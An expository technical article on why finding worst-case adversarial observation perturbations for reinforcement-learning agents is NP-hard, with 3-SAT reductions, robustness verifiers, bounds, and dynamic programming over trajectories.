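# Worst-case adversarial perturbations across a whole trajectory: why the search is NP-hard and how it is approximated

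## The problem of finding the worst sequence of perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning system that makes its output worse. For an image classifier, the change affects a single prediction. An agent that acts step by step, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a car, receives a new observation at every step. An adversary can perturb each one, and one early mistake can lead the agent into situations it would otherwise never have met. The worst case is therefore the allowed sequence of perturbations, over the whole run, that leaves the agent with the least total reward. Nobody has a practical way to find that sequence exactly for agents built on large neural networks, so researchers use attacks to estimate how low the reward can go and proofs to bound it.

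### The decision process and the adversary

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a car that drives home by satellite positioning, the state is the car's location, the action is a turn of the wheel, and the reward is a little for each metre of progress, with a heavy penalty for hitting a wall. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule, possibly random, for choosing an action from an observation. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one drive. Its number of steps is the horizon, $T$, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

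The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN), a common kind of game-playing agent, is a neural network that estimates this value for every action. Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formally models an adversary that tampers with what the agent observes. In each state $s$, the adversary picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of allowed alternatives. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment moves on from $s$. For example, tampering with a car's positioning signal may shift the reading by three metres, but it does not move the car or the wall. In the older theory of robust decision processes, by contrast, the agent sees the true state,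 and the environment's transition probabilities vary within some range. That theory is better suited to an unknown mass or length than to a false reading.

A perturbation doesn't change the true state, so it can do harm only by changing the agent's action. If the car would have steered straight anyway, the false reading does no harm. For a deterministic policy, any two perturbations that produce the same action are interchangeable, so the adversary's choice in state $s$ is effectively a choice from $\Gamma(s)$, the set of actions that some allowed perturbation can make the agent take.

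*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) writes the false observation as $s_t + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, and limits its size in a chosen norm to at most $\varepsilon$. In the paper's Atari experiments, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The network's input is an 84-by-84 grey-scale image with brightness between 0 and 1, so $\delta_t$ is a list of 7,056 numbers, and $\varepsilon = 1/255$ is one grey level in an 8-bit image. A change of this size is too small to notice by eye, but it reduced a standard DQN's average score in the game RoadRunner from 43,390 to 0.

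With these pieces, Oikarinen and colleagues define the worst-case return as

$$R_{\mathrm{wc}} = \min_{\|\delta_t\|_p \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t + \delta_t).$$

The expectation is over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The minimum is over the perturbations at all steps jointly, each separately bounded by $\varepsilon$. The next state depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, not on $s_t + \delta_t$. The rewards are summed without discounting, although training usually discounts later rewards.

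The policy in the formula is fixed, so the agent does not learn during the run or detect the perturbations. Finding the policy that does best against its own worst adversary is a different problem, and in some ways a harder one. Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal in every state.

### Committing in advance or reacting

In the formula, the minimum is outside the expectation. Taken literally, this means the adversary chooses the whole sequence $\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots$ before the run begins and cannot revise it. The adversary $\nu(s)$ of Zhang and colleagues instead observes the true state during the run and responds to it.

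An adversary that reacts to what happens can do much more damage than one that commits to its perturbations in advance. Suppose that roadworks send the car, with equal probability, into a lane with a wall on the left or on the right. A reading that is off to the left makes the car correct to the right, and vice versa. The return is −100 for a crash and 0 otherwise. An adversary that commits in advance guesses the lane correctly half the time, so the expected return is −50. One that reacts can see the lane before choosing the error, so it causes a crash every time and the return is always −100.

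If the starting state, the environment and the policy's choices are all deterministic, an adversary with a fixed list of perturbations can force exactly the same runs as one with a reactive rule. The perturbations chosen so far then determine the current state, so the reactive adversary can work out beforehand every state it will meet and write down its responses as a list. Any list is also a rule that depends only on the step number. A random starting state is enough to break this equivalence, because one list must then serve for every start. A policy that samples its actions also breaks it. In their evaluations, Oikarinen and colleagues had their agents always take the most probable action, which removes the policy's randomness but not the environment's.

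In general, a reactive adversary can do at least as much damage as a list of perturbations prepared in advance, because it can ignore what it sees and follow the list. A worst case should cover reactive adversaries too, so from here on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the lowest expected return that any allowed adversary can force. The expected return under a prepared list is still a valid upper bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$, but a guarantee that holds only against prepared lists is not a valid lower bound. In the roadworks example, someone could correctly prove that no list brings the return below −50, and a reactive adversary could still make the car crash every time.

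### Where the claim of NP-hardness comes from

In section 3.4 of their paper, Oikarinen and colleagues state that this search is NP-hard when explaining why they do not compute $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ directly. They say in one sentence that finding the worst perturbations for the possible actions in each state is NP-hard and that the number of trajectories to evaluate grows exponentially with their length. They give no proof or citation for the first claim. It is plausible, and a reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT supports it for a single step through a neural network, but the sentence combines difficulties that have little to do with each other.

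One difficulty arises within a single step. Given one observation and one network, it can be hard to determine which actions a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cause, even when $T = 1$ and there is only one decision to corrupt. The difficulty comes from the network, which turns thousands of input numbers into an action through many layers of arithmetic.

The other difficulty comes from the horizon, and it would remain even if the policy were a small table in which we could look up $\Gamma(s)$. With two possible actions at every step, there are $2^T$ action sequences, which is about a million for 20 steps and about $10^{24}$ for 80. Because of this growth, Oikarinen and colleagues limited their exhaustive search to the first 80 frames of the game Freeway.

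NP-hardness is a claim about a problem, and so about every method of solving it, while exponential growth in the number of trajectories is a claim about only one method, listing them all. A road map also has exponentially many routes between two towns, but a navigation app quickly finds the shortest without listing them. An adversary may be able to do something similar. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage done by the worst reactive adversary obeys a recursion from each state to the states that can follow it, and computing this recursion doesn't require listing trajectories. So although the second half of the sentence is true, it doesn't by itself show that the problem is hard.

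### P, NP and what hardness means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the running time grows with the size $n$ of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time (*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI). Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

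Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP-hardness with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). You can easily check a proposed group by going through the pairs, but there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one.

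You can also check a proposed sequence of damaging perturbations quickly, at least when nothing is random. You can restate the minimisation as the yes-or-no question of whether some allowed sequence brings the return down to $c$ or lower. To check a proposed sequence, you measure the size of each perturbation, run the agent for $T$ steps and add up the rewards. This is quick as long as each step is quick to simulate and the numbers in the sequence are not extremely long. Repeating the question for different values of $c$ narrows down $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$.

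Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. To show that perturbations are hard to find, one must therefore translate a problem already known to be hard into a perturbation problem. The reverse translation would show only that an algorithm for the hard problem could also find perturbations.

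A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. The general friendship problem is NP-complete, and so are deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours, the usual yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem, and tens of thousands of others. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all of them, and P would equal NP.

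NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as they grow without limit, so a particular network with a particular $\varepsilon$ may be easy. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow remarks that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and mixed-integer programming, and that a proof of NP-completeness has become a place to start looking for other approaches. If P and NP differ, a proof that finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard rules out a method that is exact and fast on every network, but leaves room for methods that are exact and usually fast, or fast and approximate.

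### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential time. A problem's running time can grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than $2^n$, as $2^{\sqrt n}$ does, and a proof of NP-hardness does not establish where in that range the problem falls. Stronger conclusions need another assumption. The lecture notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (Beame, 2024) present exponential difficulty as a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, and a reasonable one given that the best algorithms had barely improved on brute force in fifty years.

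The precise version concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to $n$ variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or", such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". There are $2^n$ possible assignments. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$. A stronger version, SETH, is the conjecture that for any constant $d < 1$, no algorithm can solve the problem in time $2^{dn}$ once the clauses are allowed to be long enough.

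Both are false. In late October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that, in the statement of Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), decides satisfiability for any fixed clause length in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every $c > 0$, and that contradicts the hypothesis. A computer-checked proof in the language Lean covers a slightly weaker bound that is also enough. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input. Within about a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained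 proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

Many papers showed that if ETH or SETH holds, some problem needs exponential time or a known algorithm is essentially the best possible. The refutation removes that premise, so these arguments no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. The same applies to any argument that uses ETH to show that finding the worst perturbation takes exponential time. The NP-hardness result still holds, because the reduction behind it does not depend on how long 3-SAT takes to solve.

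The new algorithm also does not automatically carry over to other problems. Computational Complexity gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithm still takes roughly $2^n$ time for $n$ cities because translating the problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables. If $n$ cities turned into $n^2$ variables, an algorithm only slightly better than $2^{n^2}$ would not help. The search for perturbations probably faces the same obstacle, because using the algorithm would require writing the network's arithmetic as a logical formula with many variables for each neuron.

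In any case, the algorithm makes no practical difference for inputs of realistic size. The fraction in the exponent is 1 at $n = 2^{16}$ and 0.75 at $n = 2^{64}$ (with logarithms to base 2), ignoring the hidden constant. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the parameters and found that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers already used in practice.

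Because the search is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI and Anthropic had each proved in late November that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different, but it is unclear whether that helps with the original question.

### Bounds from above and below

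Since $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is a minimum, the agent's expected return against any single adversary is an upper bound on it. This bound can be estimated, up to sampling error, by averaging the agent's returns under that attack. The agent's ordinary return is also an upper bound, because the zero perturbation is always allowed, so an attack tightens this bound only if it brings the expected return below the ordinary one.

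A single damaging sequence of perturbations shows that the return can fall to some level, and anyone can check it by running the agent. A proved lower bound, called a certificate, requires showing that no allowed sequence pushes the return below a given level. The usual method is to use a relaxation, an easier problem in which the adversary can do everything the original problem allows and more. If the return stays above some value in the relaxation, it also stays above that value in the original problem.

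In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the bounds can be exact or uninformative. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked several agents by following the network's gradient for ten small steps on each frame, looking for a perturbation that changes the agent's action. At $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the attack lowered the standard DQN's score from 21 to −21 in every run. This is the lowest possible score, so the attack found the worst case for this agent. Another standard agent, trained with A3C, still scored 21 under the same attack. This result establishes only that $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ lies between −21 and 21, the full range of possible scores.

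The attack may have been too weak. It aimed to change the agent's actions rather than lower its return, and Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that it sometimes left an agent with a slightly higher score than no attack did. Their Pong results also suggest weakness. The standard DQN averaged −20.85 at $\varepsilon = 5/255$, marginally better than at $1/255$, although a larger $\varepsilon$ allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and so cannot raise the worst-case return. The A3C agent fell to −17.85 at $5/255$, but this does not bound its worst case at $1/255$, because the perturbations responsible may exceed $1/255$.

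Some published figures are neither upper nor lower bounds on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$. For example, the greedy worst-case reward that Oikarinen and colleagues propose as a substitute can be too high or too low. When an agent has both an attack result and a certificate, the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about its worst-case reward. A wide gap may mean that the attack missed something or that the relaxation was too loose, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which. For the A3C agent at $1/255$, a certificate of 21 would prove that the attack had missed nothing, but a certificate of −21 would add no information.

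## Why a single step is already NP-hard

Suppose the run lasts one step, so the adversary adds a single perturbation $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, to the observation $s$. The agent then takes the action its network scores highest. For a given bad action, the adversary wants to know whether any allowed $\delta$ makes that action score highest. Answering this for every action gives $\Gamma(s)$, the set of actions the adversary can make the agent take.

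The network is a ReLU network, a very common type. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. If each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the allowed observations form a box. In verification, reachability is the question of whether some input in one region produces an output in another. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a robustness check is a reachability question, with the box as the input region and the wrong decisions as the output region.

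### Turning a formula into a network

To prove hardness, we translate a 3-SAT formula into a network and an observation, so that some allowed perturbation triggers the bad action exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula has $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, each containing three different variables. The network has one input $x_j$ per variable. In the unperturbed observation every input is 1/2, and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, so the adversary can move each input anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

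A literal is a variable or its negation. It enters the network as $x_j$ or as $1 - x_j$. For clause $i$, with literals $\ell_{i1}, \ell_{i2}, \ell_{i3}$, the network computes

$$y_i = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (\ell_{i1} + \ell_{i2} + \ell_{i3})\big).$$

When all inputs are 0 or 1, the sum is the number of true literals. If none are true, $y_i = 1 - 1 = 0$. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs zero and $y_i = 1$. Adding up the $y_i$ therefore gives the number of satisfied clauses.

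But the adversary can also choose fractions. In the unperturbed observation every literal equals 1/2, every clause sums to 3/2, and every $y_i$ is 1, whatever the formula. The network needs a part that rewards inputs for being 0 or 1, and two ReLUs per variable are enough:

$$|x_j - \tfrac12| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_j).$$

On the interval from 0 to 1, this reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at the two ends. The score of the bad action is

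$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j - \tfrac12|.$$

No $y_i$ exceeds 1 and no distance exceeds 1/2, so $F$ is at most $m + n/2$. It reaches that value exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. If the good action has the constant score $m + n/2$ and the bad action wins ties, the adversary can change the agent's action if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The network has $2n + m$ ReLUs and can be constructed in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for the one-step question would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

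Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrates a version of this reduction with the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor x_3 \lor x_4).$$

With three clauses and four variables, $F$ has to reach $3 + 4/2 = 5$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | Sum of distances from 1/2 | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½), unperturbed | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
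| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1, ½, ½) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 5 |

The assignment (0, 1, 0, 0) violates the last clause. Changing $x_3$ and $x_4$ to 1/2 raises that clause's value to 1, but the sum of the distances falls by the same amount, so $F$ stays at 4. Only a satisfying assignment, such as (0, 1, 1, 0), reaches 5.

The construction might seem to depend on an exact tie, which a rounding error could break. In fact there is a margin of 1. Take any input, round each $x_j$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let $D$ be the total distance moved. The distances from 1/2 then sum to $n/2 - D$. If the rounded assignment violates some clause, all three of its literals are 0 after rounding, so they summed to at most $D$ before. That clause contributes at most $D$ and the others at most $m - 1$, which gives

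$$F(x) \le (m - 1) + D + (n/2 - D) = m + n/2 - 1.$$

We can therefore lower the good action's score to $m + n/2 - \tfrac12$, or 4.5 in the example, which removes the need for a tie. Rounding any perturbation that triggers the bad action then gives a satisfying assignment.

The proof also doesn't need large perturbations. An $\varepsilon$ of half the input range would be absurd for an image, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ works if the network's first layer multiplies deviations from the original observation by $1/(2\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 1/255$ the factor is 127.5, and the rest of the network is unchanged.

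Suppose the good action earns a reward of 1 and the bad action 0. The worst-case return $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is then 0 if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if it is not. An estimate guaranteed to be within 0.4 of $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ would distinguish the two cases, so computing such an estimate is also NP-hard, even with a horizon of one step and only two actions. This proves the first half of Oikarinen and colleagues' sentence, which they state without proof.

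### The first proof and its repair

The result goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verification algorithm of that name and stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof also translated 3-SAT into a network, but it had two gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

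One gap concerned fractional inputs. To exclude them, Katz and colleagues used the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant unrelated to the perturbation size. They claimed that for $x$ between 0 and 1 the output lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But at $x = 2\varepsilon$ the output is 0, and in fact every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes the test. This breaks the reduction completely: setting every input to 1/2 satisfies all the clause units, so the translation would label every formula satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced the function with $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the same error in a different way in an extended version of their paper.

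The other gap concerned membership in NP. The obvious proof of a "yes" answer is the perturbed input itself, but Katz and colleagues did not rule out that every successful input might need far too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used as the proof a list of which ReLUs are active. Once we fix that list, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the whole network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities solvable in polynomial time. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of their article, Sälzer and Lange (2022) also proved that if a successful input exists, so does one with few enough digits to serve as the proof.

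A successful attack on one step always has a short proof, but there is probably not always a short proof that no perturbation works. Bollig shows that deciding whether no perturbation works is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which few complexity theorists expect, some networks are robust at a given observation but have no short proof of it, so any certificate method that runs in polynomial time must fail on some robust networks.

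### How simple a hard network can be

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The function $F$ above is their one-layer network with the constant $m$ added. For any positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$, the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and constant in the network is $-c$, 0 or $d$. It also stays hard if each neuron in a pure ReLU network receives at most two inputs.

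These networks still have many inputs or wide layers. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues proved that the one-step question is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer, though their networks are deep. With so few inputs, the instance has to be stored in the digits of the numbers. They use base 4 and write a bit 0 as the digit 1 and a bit 1 as the digit 3, so the string "10" becomes $3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. Numbers starting with 1 are then at most 1/2 and numbers starting with 3 are at least 3/4, which leaves a gap where the network's output can change continuously. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number. Reading the first bit would therefore require a jump, which a ReLU network can't produce because it computes a continuous function.

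The layers then read the digits and simulate a computer step by step. As in the 3-SAT construction, the adversary could try to cheat with inputs that encode nothing, which make up almost all of the four-dimensional cube. To rule these out, the network's fourth coordinate rises above zero when the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero, so such an input cannot count as a success. Bournez and colleagues derive the single-pass result from a broader theorem about networks applied repeatedly.

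This hardness depends on exact arithmetic. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for about 12 of these base-4 digits, so a four-input network on ordinary hardware cannot encode a large instance. The 3-SAT construction avoids this limit because its inputs need only be near 0 or 1.

### Approximating the smallest successful perturbation

Instead of fixing $\varepsilon$, one can ask for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and accept an approximate answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that this is also hard when size means the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Let $r_0$ be the smallest successful size and $r$ a proved lower bound on it. Their theorem is that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee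 a ratio $r_0/r$ of

$$(1 - o(1)) \ln n$$

or better for every network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Since $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, a fast method could not promise to get within a factor of about nine at that size, if we apply the asymptotic formula directly.

Weng and colleagues reduce from set cover, the problem of choosing as few of the given sets as possible while still covering every element. Each of the $d$ sets becomes an input that starts at 0, and raising that input to 1 means choosing the set. The output is positive only if, for every element, at least one set containing it has an input above $1 - 1/d$. Each chosen set therefore adds between $1 - 1/d$ and 1 to the perturbation's $\ell_1$ norm, and the smallest successful perturbation has a norm almost exactly equal to the number of sets in the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown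 that approximating set cover to within $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$, for $n$ elements, is NP-hard.

The theorem does not cover the largest-change norm used in the Atari experiments. Under that norm, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ is no larger a perturbation than changing one, so counting chosen sets is meaningless. The proof also assumes that one neuron can take the maximum or minimum of many numbers. Building these operations from ReLUs makes the network polynomially larger, which preserves a logarithmic barrier but with a smaller constant. Weng and colleagues added a corollary about running time that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the October 2026 refutation of that hypothesis removed the corollary's support.

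In their experiments on small networks, the fast lower bounds were within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum that Reluplex found, and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. Larger networks were too slow to solve exactly, so the true minimum is known only to lie between the better lower bound and the smallest perturbation found by an attack. In the $\ell_1$ norm, averaged over 100 images, these were 5.1 and 17.3 for a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and 0.86 and 22.2 for a seven-layer network that classifies small colour photographs.

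### What makes an instance easy

All the hardness comes from ReLUs that can be either active or inactive, depending on the perturbation. If the policy's scores are linear functions of the observation, there are none. With two actions whose weight vectors are $w_{\text{good}}$ and $w_{\text{bad}}$, the adversary should move each input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction favours the bad action. This improves the bad action's score relative to the good one by

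$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{\text{bad},i} - w_{\text{good},i}|,$$

and the attack succeeds if the improvement exceeds the good action's lead. For an Atari image with 7,056 pixels, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and an average weight difference of 0.01, the improvement is about 0.28. With more than two actions, the bad action has to beat all the others at once, which is a linear program and still takes only polynomial time.

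A ReLU network can be nearly as easy. Weng and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit for the sum entering each neuron, valid for every allowed perturbation. A neuron is always active if both limits are positive and always inactive if both are negative, and in either case it behaves linearly. Only the remaining neurons, usually called unstable, require a choice between active and inactive. If there are $k$ of them, solving at most $2^k$ linear programs gives the exact answer. This takes polynomial time if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the network's size.

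In the three-clause example with $\varepsilon = 1/2$, all 11 ReLUs are unstable, so this count allows for $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ linear programs. The same network needs far fewer with a different observation, (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. No input can cross 1/2, which fixes the eight ReLUs that measure distances. The literals of the first two clauses always sum to at least 1.6, which fixes two more. Only the last clause, whose sum can range from 0.8 to 1.4, remains undecided, so two linear programs are enough.

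The search is also easier when the network has both few inputs and few layers. Each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and 100 lines create at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. The network is linear within each region, so one can check them all. For any fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. This bound doesn't apply to the one-layer construction of Sälzer and Lange, which uses many inputs, or to the four-input construction of Bournez and colleagues, which uses many layers.

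Image-based agents have many inputs. Even if the adversary could only leave each pixel unchanged or shift it up or down by one grey level, an 84-by-84 image would allow $3^{7056}$ perturbations, roughly $10^{3366}$. For these agents, whether an exact answer is feasible to compute depends mostly on keeping the number of unstable neurons small.

### Complete verifiers on real networks

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always finds either a successful perturbation or a proof that none exists. Such programs have settled many questions about real networks despite the hardness results. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Trying every combination of active and inactive neurons would mean checking up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex splits a neuron into its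 two cases only when necessary, and many neurons never need splitting. It proved, for example, that a network would always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far enough away, and that for certain inputs no small perturbation changed the advice. Even so, checking a single input to a network of this size could take a few hours, according to Weng and colleagues.

Newer verifiers combine fast bounds with a search called branch and bound. They first compute an upper bound on the bad action's lead over the whole box. If this bound is negative, no perturbation works. Otherwise, they pick an unstable neuron, treat its active and inactive cases separately, and compute a tighter bound for each. They discard a case as soon as its bound is negative and keep splitting the others. With $k$ unstable neurons this can still lead to $2^k$ cases, but good bounds often eliminate large groups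 of them early. The program α,β-CROWN works this way and computes its bounds on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won that year's annual competition for verifiers, ahead of 12 other tools.

A tool can score highly in this competition without solving most of the problems. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, even if every tool timed out on most of it. The problems also aren't a random sample. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours, and the participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. The competition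 is good evidence about which verifier is best, but much weaker evidence about how often an arbitrary network can be verified.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every operation, so a proof may fail for inputs extremely close to the boundary between two decisions. The organisers tightened the rules on this for 2026, and a counterexample now overrules another tool's proof only if its input lies strictly within the allowed region and the network produces the forbidden output when run on standard software.

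This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst instances. Trained networks are not built to encode difficult 3-SAT formulas, and at the small $\varepsilon$ people usually care about, they often have structure that a verifier can exploit. But a network's size alone is not enough to tell whether verifying it will be manageable.

Even if each verification problem is manageable, an agent's trajectory contains many of them. Ladner and colleagues give 3.6 minutes per problem as an example time limit. For an agent with three actions, checking the two alternative actions at each of 80 frames would take almost ten hours at that rate. That covers a single trajectory, and every alternative action found to be possible can lead to observations that the verifier has not yet examined.

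## How trajectories multiply with the horizon, and when dynamic programming avoids listing them

Each alternative action that a perturbation can cause starts a new branch of the run, and each branch can split again at the next step. If the adversary can cause any of $b$ actions at every step, there are $b^T$ action sequences of length $T$. Three actions over 80 steps give $3^{80}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$, sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about $5 \times 10^{21}$ years to check them all.

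There are far fewer action sequences when most steps are safe. If the adversary can change the action at only 8 of the 80 steps, and has two actions to choose from each time, there are $2^8 = 256$ sequences. Some agents come close to this. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a DQN to resist perturbations and proved that, at 89.4% of steps in Pong, no perturbation of size 1/255 changes its action. That leaves between 8 and 9 steps in every 80 open to attack. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon. At the same rate, a run of 1,000 steps has 106 open ones, and two actions at each give about $8 \times 10^{31}$ sequences. The share of safe steps may also drop under attack, because a wrong action can take the agent into states where its choice is easier to change.

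Randomness in the environment makes listing even less practical. If every action has two possible outcomes and the adversary reacts to them, its plan must contain a response to every sequence of outcomes. If the adversary can cause either of two actions at each step, there are $2^{2^T - 1}$ plans over $T$ steps, which is about two billion for five steps and $9 \times 10^{307}$ for ten.

### Working backwards from the end

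Many of these sequences lead to the same state, so the adversary does not have to evaluate each one separately. In a simplified version of the game Freeway, a chicken moves up, moves down or stays put at each step while the cars follow a fixed timetable. After $t$ steps there are $3^t$ action sequences, but the chicken can be at no more than $2t + 1$ heights. Its future rewards depend only on its height and the step number. The worst that can happen from a given height at step 50 is therefore the same for every sequence that reaches that point, and it needs to be computed only once. Over 80 steps, the adversary has to choose an action in at most $80^2 = 6{,}400$ combinations of step and height. With three actions in each, it evaluates at most 19,200 cases instead of $1.5 \times 10^{38}$ sequences.

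Dynamic programming is the general form of this shortcut. Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected reward that the adversary can force from step $t$ to the end of the run if the agent is in state $s$. Steps run from 0 to $T - 1$, so nothing remains to be lost at the end and $V_T(s) = 0$. For a deterministic policy, the earlier values follow from the later ones:

$$V_t(s) = \min_{a \in \Gamma(s)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

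Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next. For a fixed starting state $s_0$, the worst-case return $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is $V_0(s_0)$. If the starting state is random, $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the average of $V_0$ over the possible starts.

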